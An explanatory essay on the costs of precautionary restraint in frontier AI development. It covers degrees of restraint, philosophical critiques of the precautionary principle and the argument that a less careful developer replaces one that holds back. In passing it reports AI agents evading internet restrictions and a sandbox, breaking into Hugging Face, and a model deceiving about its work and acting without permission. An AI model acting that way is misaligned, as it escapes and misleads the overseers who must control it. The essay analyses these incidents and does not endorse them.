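# The costs of holding back dangerous AI capabilities

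## What is precautionary restraint, and what can it cost?

Precautionary restraint means choosing not to build an AI capability, or to delay it or limit access to it, because it might cause grave harm, even though no one has yet proven that it would. A company exercises restraint when it shelves a finished model or offers it only to customers it has checked. A government does so when it bans some kinds of development or requires a license for them. Restraint applies to dangerous capabilities, which are abilities of an AI system that could contribute to mass harm, such as finding flaws in software, aiding weapons work or automating AI research.

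Many dangerous AI capabilities also protect people. A program that finds software flaws can help a thief exploit them or an engineer repair them. A common objection to restraint is therefore that it can defeat its own purpose. A developer who holds back may keep useful tools from defenders, learn less about the danger, delay the technology's benefits, and let less careful developers take the lead.

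The argument mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California's Senate Bill 53 of September 2025 (reproduced in the legal database AGORA) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

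That kind of escape is a form of loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that regaining control could be very expensive or impossible.

### Four degrees of restraint

The most thorough form of restraint is not to train the system at all. It is also the form that governments could most easily check, as Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026), because training needs far more hardware than running the finished model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, while running it takes only a few. Training produces a file of weights, the parameters for the strength of connections in a neural network (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International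 AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte and fit on a pocket drive, so a government might have no way to prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

No large company has permanently given up frontier training, but OpenAI briefly came close to this degree of restraint in September 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) got around its internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system sent an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run ended about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had added further precautions.

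At the second degree, a developer trains the system and keeps it inside the company. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to release in October 2026. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A model kept inside the company can still do harm. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* notes that many of the publicly known security incidents with agents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never planned to release. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

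The third degree of restraint is trusted access, which means releasing a capability to vetted users, such as defenders of critical software, either before the public or instead of it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which only a handful of organisations could use at first. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version followed less than three months after that decision.

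That public version was an example of the fourth degree, release with some abilities blocked. The current pair of models shows how close the third and fourth degrees can be. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's filters block most biology research and high-risk security tasks, such as writing code that exploits a flaw. An older Claude model answers those requests instead.

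These filters are adjustable, and they make mistakes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the announcement of the first public version, acknowledges that the company tuned them conservatively to release quickly. It says they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. By November, in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version.

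Trusted access and blocked abilities both depend on the developer keeping the model's weights to itself. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that nobody can recall the weights once they are released, and that the safeguards are relatively easy to remove. Abilities can also spread more slowly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. This transfers some of the ability without anyone copying the weights. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 screened for attempts at distillation as well as requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

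### One actor or many

How much an act of restraint achieves depends heavily on who else joins in. In his essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes restraint that one actor can practise alone from restraint that several practise together.

An actor working alone has two options. It can burn a lead, which means slowing down for safety only as far as it can without being overtaken, or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. Both are attractive because nobody else has to agree. But burning a lead gains only as much time as the actor is ahead, which may be very little if everyone is racing, and dropping out leaves the remaining racers as dangerous as before. Carlsmith still sees reasons why someone might drop out. They may be unwilling to cause the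 disaster themselves, hope to ease the pressure on others a little, or want to put the freed resources into safety research that everybody can use.

Restraint by many actors can come from an agreement between companies, national regulation or a treaty. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for this kind of restraint in September 2026 when he urged a slowdown in frontier development, which CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* mentions. Within one country, a regulator can require every company to show that its next system is safe, as regulators already do for nuclear power and commercial flight, and Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about this approach. No equivalent body exists between countries. A state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, so Barnett concludes that almost any lasting restraint needs international verification.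 For superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and calls for global enforcement, on the ground that anyone who built such a system anywhere would threaten everyone.

A body that can stop AI development across the world holds a great deal of power, especially if it also runs the only project allowed to continue. Carlsmith, who favours serious work on restraint, calls this concentration of power the most salient way restraint could do more harm than good. The concern applies much less to a single company that decides to wait.

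### The case for holding back

Carlsmith starts from the premises that safety work takes time and that AI development comes in stages. If at some stage developers have too little time to make sure that the next generation of systems will not destroy or disempower humanity, they fail, and there may be no second attempt. AI systems that do safety research would speed up the work, which is a strong reason to build them, but how long they have to work would still matter. So anyone who accepts that humanity would need a slowdown to survive in some realistic futures, but rejects slowdowns in general, is in effect planning to lose in those futures. The argument does not apply to people who think such futures are fantasy, and Carlsmith explicitly sets them aside. The argument also shows only that time is valuable, and a particular act of restraint may gain very little of it.

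### Four costs

The first cost is displacement, in which development shifts from an actor that holds back to others that do not. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay in favour of taking slowdowns seriously, reports a version of this worry from the blogger Scott Alexander. He argues that safety campaigners have most influence in the United States and over the friendliest and most careful companies, so if those are the ones who listen, the first to reach dangerous AI will be those who did not. Bad rules could have the same effect within one country. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing AI, warns that regulation full of loopholes creates an "honor system", under which the people most concerned about the risks leave AI development while others carry on.

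All of this assumes that a rival is close enough behind to take over. That depends on the catch-up time, which is the time between one developer reaching a capability and another matching it.

Restraint can also delay defensive use, which is the use of a dangerous capability to prevent or limit harm, because filters block requests based on their content, whatever the user's intention. For example, Fable blocks penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system to find its weak points, although companies routinely pay people to do this to their own systems. Trusted access is meant to get around this problem, but vetting takes effort and few users are approved at first. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks, who said when Anthropic's programme for defenders had about 200 partners that a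 capability in so few hands "barely moves the needle for the industry". His remark is an opinion with no measurement behind it, and his company sells security products. Still, most of the world's software belongs to organisations that were not among the 200.

Restraint can also limit what developers learn about safety. OpenAI had to train and test GPT-6.1 Astra to learn that it deceived its users more than the previous model did. In the September halt, the company suspended evaluations along with training, and evaluations are how a developer finds out what its systems do. Grace lists a stronger version of this concern among the common objections to slowing down. Safety work may go best just before the dangerous system arrives, in which case the right plan would be to get as close as possible and stop there. Carlsmith takes the concern seriously and wants any pause to leave room for research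 on real AI systems. How much safety knowledge is lost therefore depends a good deal on what a developer or government forbids.

Finally, restraint delays benefits. Even if every rival observed it and it ended at the right moment, whatever good safe AI can do would come later. Meanwhile, people go on dying of other causes, about 60 million a year by the figure Carlsmith uses, and civilisation remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Background risk is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from such causes, meaning those other than advanced AI. How much this risk matters depends partly on whose interests count. Grace observes that a somewhat later arrival makes little difference to future generations, while people alive now might die just before AI could have greatly extended their lives.

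A single decision to hold back a capability cannot incur all four costs in full. If a rival supplies the capability at once, displacement is severe, but the benefits and defensive tools still arrive roughly on time. There is no displacement if nobody else supplies it, but the benefits are late. Delay and displacement can both partly occur, for instance when a rival takes a year to catch up and then sells something less safe.

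### Compared with what?

From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium. Grace estimates that the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide during that period. Vaccine trials can injure volunteers, but the alternative was an epidemic without a vaccine, not a world in which nobody got hurt. The cost of the ban was the number of deaths that an earlier vaccine would have prevented. That number is certainly smaller than the disease's total death toll, but it could be very large, or zero if no candidate would have worked.

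The same comparison applies to AI, and it can favour either withholding or release. Suppose a company withholds a model that finds software flaws. If a competitor would release an equally good one a month later, the company has prevented one month of attacks with such tools and deprived defenders of one month of repairs. If no competitor would get there for three years, both the attacks prevented and the repairs lost increase. Which increases faster depends on what attackers and defenders would do with the model, and can't be determined just from the fact that the model is dangerous.

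California's act contains a limited version of this test. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in substantially similar form, so a model that repeats a chemistry textbook does not count as adding to the danger. But the other source must be something "other than a foundation model", the act's term for broad general-purpose AI, so a developer cannot point to a competitor's chatbot that gives the same answer.

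## Can a precautionary rule forbid restraint as well as development?

A strong precautionary rule forbids any activity that might cause catastrophe unless someone shows that it is safe. The rule therefore forbids developing advanced AI, which might cause a catastrophe and which nobody has shown to be safe. But nobody has shown that doing without advanced AI is safe either. If holding back might also end in catastrophe, the rule forbids both options and gives no guidance on which to choose.

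### Weak and strong versions

Precaution entered the law through environmental policy. West Germany adopted a forerunner of the precautionary principle in the mid-1970s. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reported that at least 14 international documents contained some version of it.

Versions of the precautionary principle differ a good deal in strength. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference issued in 1992, says that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This removes one excuse for doing nothing but doesn't require any particular action. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, the work of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, goes further.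 It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in all such formulations: a damage condition (how bad the harm must be), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence must be) and a remedy (what to do when both conditions hold).

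| Version | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full certainty | Do not postpone cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty |
| Wingspread Statement | Harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautionary measures; the proponent must make the case for safety |
| Strong precautionary rule | Catastrophe | The harm is possible and nobody has shown the activity to be safe | Forbid the activity |

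Critics call the weak versions of the precautionary principle trivial, since no sensible person demands certainty before taking precautions, and the strong versions incoherent. The charge of triviality is hard to reconcile with history. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, opponents of regulation have often pointed to a lack of proof when there was already some evidence of harm. In cases such as asbestos and lung disease, proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. The charge of incoherence is more serious and is the one that matters for strong rules about AI.

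### How a rule can forbid every option

Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, gives the best-known statement of the argument. A strong precautionary rule forbids any option that creates a risk of the relevant harm. In the cases that regulators argue about, every option creates such a risk, including doing nothing, so the rule forbids them all. In one of his examples, the rule forbids building a nuclear reactor because it might melt down, but a country without reactors may burn more coal, which brings risks to health and the climate. Sunstein objects that the principle "leads in no direction at all", not that it leads to too much caution.

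Suppose a government must decide whether to let a developer build a powerful AI system. Building it carries a 5% chance of catastrophe and refraining carries a 3% chance, perhaps because the system would have helped to stop a pandemic, or because a less careful developer would build one instead. If the government's rule allows an option only when its chance of catastrophe is negligible, say below 0.1%, then the rule forbids both options, even though the government must choose one of them.

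If the government cares only about avoiding catastrophe, it has enough information to decide, because 3% is less than 5%. The rule doesn't take this difference into account, since it sorts options into allowed and forbidden without ranking them. One formal version, which the philosopher Martin Peterson proposed in 2003, rules out any act with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently bad outcome, so in this example it rules out every option.

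Sunstein argues that such rules seem to give guidance because of several habits of thought. People mind losses more than they value equal gains, so they give more weight to the harm from a new technology than to the benefits they would miss without it. They tend to believe that nature is benign and that danger comes from human intervention. They notice risks that come easily to mind, neglect how improbable some of them are, and overlook the side effects of regulation. These habits may explain why people overlook the 3%, but they don't show that the figure is 3% rather than 0.03%. If it were 0.03%, the government's rule would work.

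The economist Alan Randall, a defender of precaution whose answer the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses, argues that Sunstein wrongly assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most real formulations apply only to severe dangers, and case studies of past regulation suggest that the two sides are seldom balanced. The Wingspread Statement also calls for decision-makers to examine the full range of alternatives, "including no action", in a sentence that Sunstein left out when he quoted the statement in 2003. Randall's reply successfully defends much environmental precaution. It is a weaker defense of a strong rule about AI, because the dangers on both sides may be catastrophic, and a fixed threshold fails whenever both exceed it, even if one is much greater than the other.

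Another reply appeals to the moral difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it. If the duty not to cause a catastrophe outweighs the duty to prevent one, then the 5% counts for more than the 3%. Daniel Steel objects in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that regulating is also an action, so a government causes any harm that follows from its regulations. This is a good objection to bans, but it has much less force against a company that decides not to build, which is one reason a developer's own restraint is easier to defend on these grounds than a government's.

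### Peterson's proof

Peterson also argued against rules that do compare options. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), he proved two theorems, each showing that a minimal precautionary rule conflicts with conditions he thinks any reasonable decision rule should meet.

Under the rule in Peterson's first theorem, an option is better if it is less likely to have a fatal outcome, and options equally likely to have one are equally good. Suppose two designs for an AI system each have a 5% chance of catastrophe. Design A has a 60% chance of modest benefits and a 35% chance of great ones, while design B has a 35% chance of modest benefits and a 60% chance of great ones. The two designs are equally good under the rule. But Peterson also assumes that, other things being equal, making a worse outcome less likely is an improvement, which makes B better. A defender of precaution can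 avoid this contradiction by letting ordinary benefits decide between equally dangerous options.

The second theorem is harder to escape. It has four premises:

- **Precaution.** If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, choose the safer one, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
- **The Archimedean condition.** If the mix of non-fatal outcomes gets worse, some non-negligible cut in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
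- **Dominance.** If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever the state of the world, the other is not preferable to it.
- **Total order.** The decision-maker can rank all the options consistently.

The conflict is mainly between the precautionary premise and the Archimedean condition. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of catastrophe, and its ordinary benefits become less likely. By the Archimedean condition, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe, say to 3%, exactly compensates for this, so the altered project is as good as the original. If that reduction is large enough for the precautionary premise to apply, the altered project is also strictly better than the original, which is a contradiction.

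Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, points out that Peterson's theorem does not make the principle contradict itself. The principle conflicts with other norms, which someone could give up instead. He thinks people should give up the Archimedean condition, under which a trade is always available, because the idea of precaution, as Peterson himself describes it, is that some outcomes are too bad for any benefit to compensate. He also argues that the theorem covers only cases in which people can list the possible outcomes, whereas precaution matters most when they can't.

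His remaining objection is that Peterson's precautionary premise compares options only by their single most likely fatal scenario. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways to repair it. Suppose, for illustration, that one method kills the repair team in a single scenario with a 10% chance, and the other kills them in ten different scenarios with about a 4% chance each. Under Peterson's premise, the team should use the second method because 4% is less than 10%, but no advocate of precaution would want that, since it raises the team's total chance of dying from 10% to about 40%.

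Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, has since derived both conflicts from much weaker assumptions. He drops dominance and total order, and allows for options that nobody can rank against each other. He replaces the Archimedean condition with the assumption that, in at least one pair of options, the one with a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe is still acceptable. Boyer-Kassem can reject even that, but he would then have to hold that no ordinary benefit, however large, justifies a sufficiently large extra chance of catastrophe. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, similarly finds that precaution as a decision rule is difficult to combine with any trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary goods.

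Peterson and Sunstein therefore have different targets. Peterson's minimal rule can settle the government's choice, since it requires refraining if two percentage points is a sufficient difference. But it can't give any weight to the benefits of building.

### What the repairs give up

A simple repair is to set a minimum standard of evidence, so that only well-supported dangers trigger the rule. If the 5% comes from tests on existing models and the 3% is a guess, the standard excludes the 3% and the rule allows refraining. But pandemics have a long historical record and no one has ever observed an AI catastrophe, so a strict standard might instead exclude the 5% and allow building. Steel adds that the paralysis returns whenever the precaution's own dangers meet the standard. This repair also gives up some of the original purpose of precaution, which was to act on early and incomplete evidence.

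The philosopher Stephen Gardiner instead limits when the principle applies. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is far too cautious for general use because it prefers an option whose possible outcomes are worth 7 or 6 to one whose outcomes are worth 15 or 5, even if the 5 is very unlikely. Gardiner therefore adopts it only when nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence, the decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. His everyday example is buying insurance.

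The government's choice fails the first condition because it has probabilities. Even without them, maximin would give no answer, because building and refraining could both end in catastrophe, so neither offers a guaranteed minimum to fall back on. The second condition may not hold either, since many people care a great deal about the medicines that AI might produce. Gardiner's rule avoids paralysis by not applying to such cases. Steel objects that the cases it does cover are easy ones, where most other decision rules would recommend the same thing.

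Maximin may not be the right expression of caution. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, and would certainly do some harm to animals that drink the water. He values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. The worst result is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so the maximin choice is to do nothing. But doing nothing could turn out up to 7 points worse than treating the lake, while treating it could turn out at most 5 points worse than doing nothing. Under minimax regret, a rule that minimises this shortfall, the choice is to treat the lake. Hansson thinks maximin is the properly cautious rule. Others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits, which critics of AI restraint say precautionary reasoning leaves out.

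Steel's solution is to apply the rule to the precautions it recommends. He uses "version" of the principle to mean a rule that specifies all three of Manson's parts, and he requires the remedy to be proportional to the threat, which means it must be consistent and efficient. A remedy is consistent if the version that recommends it would not also forbid it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent remedies. To find a suitable version, regulators first choose a safety target, then the least demanding knowledge condition that gives consistent advice. Steel's overarching requirement is that uncertainty must not become a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats.

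The government's original rule fails the consistency test because it forbids refraining as well as building. In a purely numerical example, the closest equivalent of Steel's solution is to raise the threshold until it rules out only one option. Any threshold between 3% and 5% would forbid building but allow refraining. If a one-year delay reduced the danger as much as a permanent ban, the delay would be the more efficient choice.

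This works, but the government now accepts a 3% chance of catastrophe. It also no longer has a fixed standard of safety, because it chose the threshold by comparing the alternatives. If new evidence put the risk of refraining at 7%, the same procedure would forbid refraining and allow building. Steel would probably not mind, since he wants a principle that can't justify harmful precautions. He mentions preemptive war, which the principle can't be used to defend if no version of it can consistently recommend an invasion. But the need to compare risks will disappoint people who hoped that precaution alone would settle the case against advanced AI.

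Sunstein's own fix is an anti-catastrophe principle, which reserves special precautions for the very worst outcomes when regulators cannot assign probabilities to them. This avoids paralyzing ordinary decisions but gives up precaution against lesser harms. America's *Laws of Fear*, a hostile review of his book, mentions more than 60,000 deaths a year in the United States from industrial toxins, a steady toll that a rule about catastrophes could easily miss. Both of the government's options might also lead to catastrophe, so it would have to weigh one against the other, and the principle provides no method for doing that.

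Stewart suggests weighing trade-offs first and applying precaution second. The decision-maker keeps every option that has the highest expected value on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities, then uses a precautionary rule to choose among those. Suppose experts' estimates of the risk of building range from 1% to 10%, and building has the higher expected value on the low estimates while refraining has it on the high ones. Both options pass the first stage, and the precautionary rule favours refraining at the second. If everyone agreed on the probabilities, the first stage would normally leave only one option, and the precautionary rule would not be needed.

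Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, rejects the precautionary approach altogether. His proactionary principle treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable and places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict it. It also requires people to count the harm restrictions do and the opportunities they forgo. That requirement is sound, and Steel's tests partly meet it. But assigning the burden of proof doesn't show which option is safer. When nobody can support an estimate of the danger from either building or holding back, the side with the burden loses, so More's principle permits building and a strong precautionary rule forbids it on the same evidence.

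### Two ways to defeat oneself

People who call restraint self-defeating may mean that a rule has contradictory requirements, as the government's did. Or they may mean that its requirements are clear, but following them brings about what the rule was supposed to prevent. Derek Parfit analysed this second, causal kind of self-defeat in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called a theory indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well as a result. Parfit argued that this need not refute the theory, because the theory itself may then require people to act on different motives.

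Suppose a careful developer follows the rule "never build a system that might cause catastrophe", and so declines to build a system that it would have built with a 5% risk. If a careless rival then builds one with an 8% risk, following the rule has made catastrophe more likely. The rule is consistent, so the problem can't be fixed by rewording it to remove a contradiction. The developer would have to change what the rival does or accept that refraining carries an 8% risk. How often rivals step in this way is an empirical question.

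Whether a precautionary rule forbids restraint also depends on the rule's aim. If the aim is to prevent catastrophe, a developer whose restraint puts the world in more danger has worked against it. If the aim is that the developer should not be the one who causes a catastrophe, the same restraint achieves it. The second aim is one of the reasons Carlsmith gives for dropping out of the race. A developer can hold it consistently, but can't offer it as a way of making everyone safer.

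### Precaution in arguments about AI

Philosophers who write about AI mostly use weaker forms of precaution. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to an editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. Because wrongly dismissing such a risk could lead to billions of deaths, Price places a much heavier burden of proof on those who want to dismiss it, and he says *Nature* could not have had the expertise to meet that burden.

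Sunstein's argument doesn't undermine this as a rule about what deserves attention, because people can take more than one danger seriously. The same low bar applies to catastrophes that restraint might cause. But Price also offers a crude upper limit for the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI, borrowed from commercial aviation: about one serious accident in 10 million flights. If a government applied that limit to every option, refraining, with a 3% risk, would exceed it by an enormous margin, and the paralysis would return.

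In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is. Their version is closer to the Rio Declaration's than to a strong precautionary rule. It avoids the contradiction of forbidding both development and restraint, because states can have a duty to address one risk and also a duty to address another. But it leaves open whether states should ban, delay or merely supervise AI development.

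Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, doubts that precaution would require a ban on risky AI, or even permit one. Without appealing to the dangers of refraining, she draws on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma to point out that the verdict depends on whether people judge choices one at a time or together. Suppose that each new model adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and that the rule forbids anything above 1%. Each model passes on its own, but fifty together carry a risk of nearly 5%, so a regulator who looked at the whole series would stop it. The principle doesn't determine which way to judge, and Vredenburgh expects politicians, who have been short-sighted about climate change, to judge each model on its own.

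Her argument applies equally to delay. One more month without advanced AI adds very little background risk, but fifty years without it may add a lot. A fair comparison therefore has to judge development and restraint over the same period. Critics of restraint who weigh decades of forgone benefits against the risk of a single model make the opposite mistake from the politicians.

### Can safety work make the disaster worse?

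In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present the argument that safety work is causally self-defeating as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion. In their example, a rock climber is four feet off the ground, and you are certain that she will eventually fall. She asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. You should refuse, because she would fall further and might die.

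The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The greater AI's expected power at the first failure, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise AI's expected power at the first failure.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

It follows that nobody should provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They exempt precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising doesn't help the instruments become more dangerous.

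Optimists deny the first premise and expect safety to stay ahead of danger. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety would have to improve faster than the possible damage grows. Suppose the first failure kills 10,000 people without safety work but would kill a million with it. Safety work then lowers the expected deaths from that failure only if it reduces the chance of failure below 1%. They doubt that safety work can become reliable enough, because it depends on fallible people and institutions, and because near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than random destruction. Even if AI strengthened protection and danger equally, a temporary imbalance could be disastrous.

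Another response is to limit the damage from a fall, which weakens the second premise. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures of this kind are worthwhile. For instance, they concede that giving the climber handles to grab on the way down could be a great idea. But they argue that the same human weaknesses limit such measures, and that some damage, such as loss of life, is irreversible.

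The argument looks weakest where it treats the first failure as a guide to everything that follows. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. If you can save only the village, you should, even though the first attack will then be larger. They agree, but reply that AI may be different because a small disaster might lead people to prevent the large one. Elsewhere, however, they argue that people and organisations learn from failures too slowly to keep pace with AI. If so, an early disaster does little to prevent the later one, and withholding safety measures adds 10,000 deaths to the million. Their conclusion follows only if an early disaster stops AI from growing more capable, or at least limits that growth considerably.

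Warnings can also come without a mass-casualty failure. OpenAI's temporary halt in September 2026 began with an alert from its monitoring system, so in that case a safety measure helped to bring about the halt.

Vredenburgh also raises problems for the related strategy of deploying AI and hoping that an accident leads to a ban. A regulator who deliberately left safety rules weak for this purpose would be using the victims as a means to an end. The accident would also have to be bad enough to change policy but not bad enough to end humanity. And some dangers may give no such warning. Banks, for example, can absorb shocks for years while their reserves shrink, then fail together once the system passes a tipping point.

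Even if Cappelen and colleagues' argument succeeds, it doesn't count against every form of restraint. A limit on training keeps systems less powerful, so a failure would do less damage, and they list bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from their argument. The argument counts more against a company that keeps a model from the public while training stronger ones, because this may postpone the first serious failure until the company's internal systems are much more powerful.

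## If one developer holds back, does a less careful one take its place?

The replacement argument holds that a careful developer should keep competing because a less careful one would otherwise take its place. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it revised its safety policy in February 2026, warning that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. Philosophers were already discussing the argument in the 1970s in relation to weapons research.

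In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams described George, a chemist in poor health who has small children and cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the colleague replies that the job will otherwise go to a chemist who has no such scruples and will push the research along faster. Utilitarians judge actions by their results alone, so they must say that George should obviously take the job. Williams thought this was far from obvious. He objected that utilitarianism makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what George does himself.

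In Williams's story, George knows that someone will replace him and that the replacement will be worse. People dispute whether either is true of AI companies. George can also do some good simply by working slowly, but an AI company that works slowly soon has no influence over which system comes first. A company therefore has to do the dangerous work well if it wants to be the safer alternative.

Jonathan Glover took up the same excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) and separated it from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred bandits who find a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any single bandit did, but the whole village goes hungry. Glover concluded that small contributions still count, in proportion to their size. On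 that view, a company can't excuse itself by saying that it speeds up AI only slightly.

This doesn't answer a bandit who says that others would have taken his share of the beans anyway. Anyone who cares about consequences has to check whether that is true, and whether a refusal would influence anybody else. Glover called the alternative the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist: let the evil come into the world, but not through me. A developer who holds to that principle can refuse without figures on either question.

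### When leaving raises the risk

Suppose that several developers are competing to build the same dangerous system, and that what happens to the world depends on which of them gets there first. One is more careful than the others. Whether it should stay in the race depends on four quantities:

- *s* is the chance that the careful developer gets there first.
- *r* is the risk of catastrophe if it does.
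- *q* is the risk if one of the others gets there first while the careful developer is still competing.
- *q′* is the risk from the others once the careful developer has left.

If the careful developer stays, the total risk is *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *q*. If it leaves, the total risk is *q′*. Leaving therefore makes things worse when

*q′* > *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *q*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer has a 40% chance of being first, and that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if it is first and 10% if another developer is. If the careful developer stays in the race, the overall risk is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 10% = 8%. If it leaves, another developer will be first, so leaving reduces the overall risk only if it also brings the others' risk below 8%.

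Equivalently, leaving lowers the total risk only if *q* − *q′* is greater than *s* × (*q* − *r*). The departure has to reduce the others' risk by more than the careful developer's safety advantage multiplied by its chance of winning. Here that threshold is 0.4 × 5, or two percentage points. For a developer with only a 10% chance of being first, it would be half a point, so a company far behind the leaders gives up much less safety by leaving.

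If rivals carry on exactly as before, *q′* equals *q* and leaving can only do harm. This result is so permissive that a company whose own system had a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe could use it to justify continuing, as long as it estimated its rivals' risk at 50%.

The result also depends on the assumption that only the first system matters. Carlsmith points out that a second developer may add to the danger from the first, because its safety measures can fail when the first developer's do not. If both systems get built and their risks of 5% and 10% are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. If the careful developer leaves, the risk falls to 10%, even though the careless one remains. The assumption fits a system powerful enough to decide the outcome on its own, but it fits accidents and misuse much less well, since every additional company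 adds its own chance of a leak or an escape.

### Is the developer really more careful?

Companies are poor judges of their own caution, so outside ratings are useful. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, had a panel of experts grade seven companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) failed. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as people. The grades cover policies and disclosure, and nobody knows how to convert them into a chance of catastrophe, but they suggest a much bigger difference between the top group and the bottom than within the top group.

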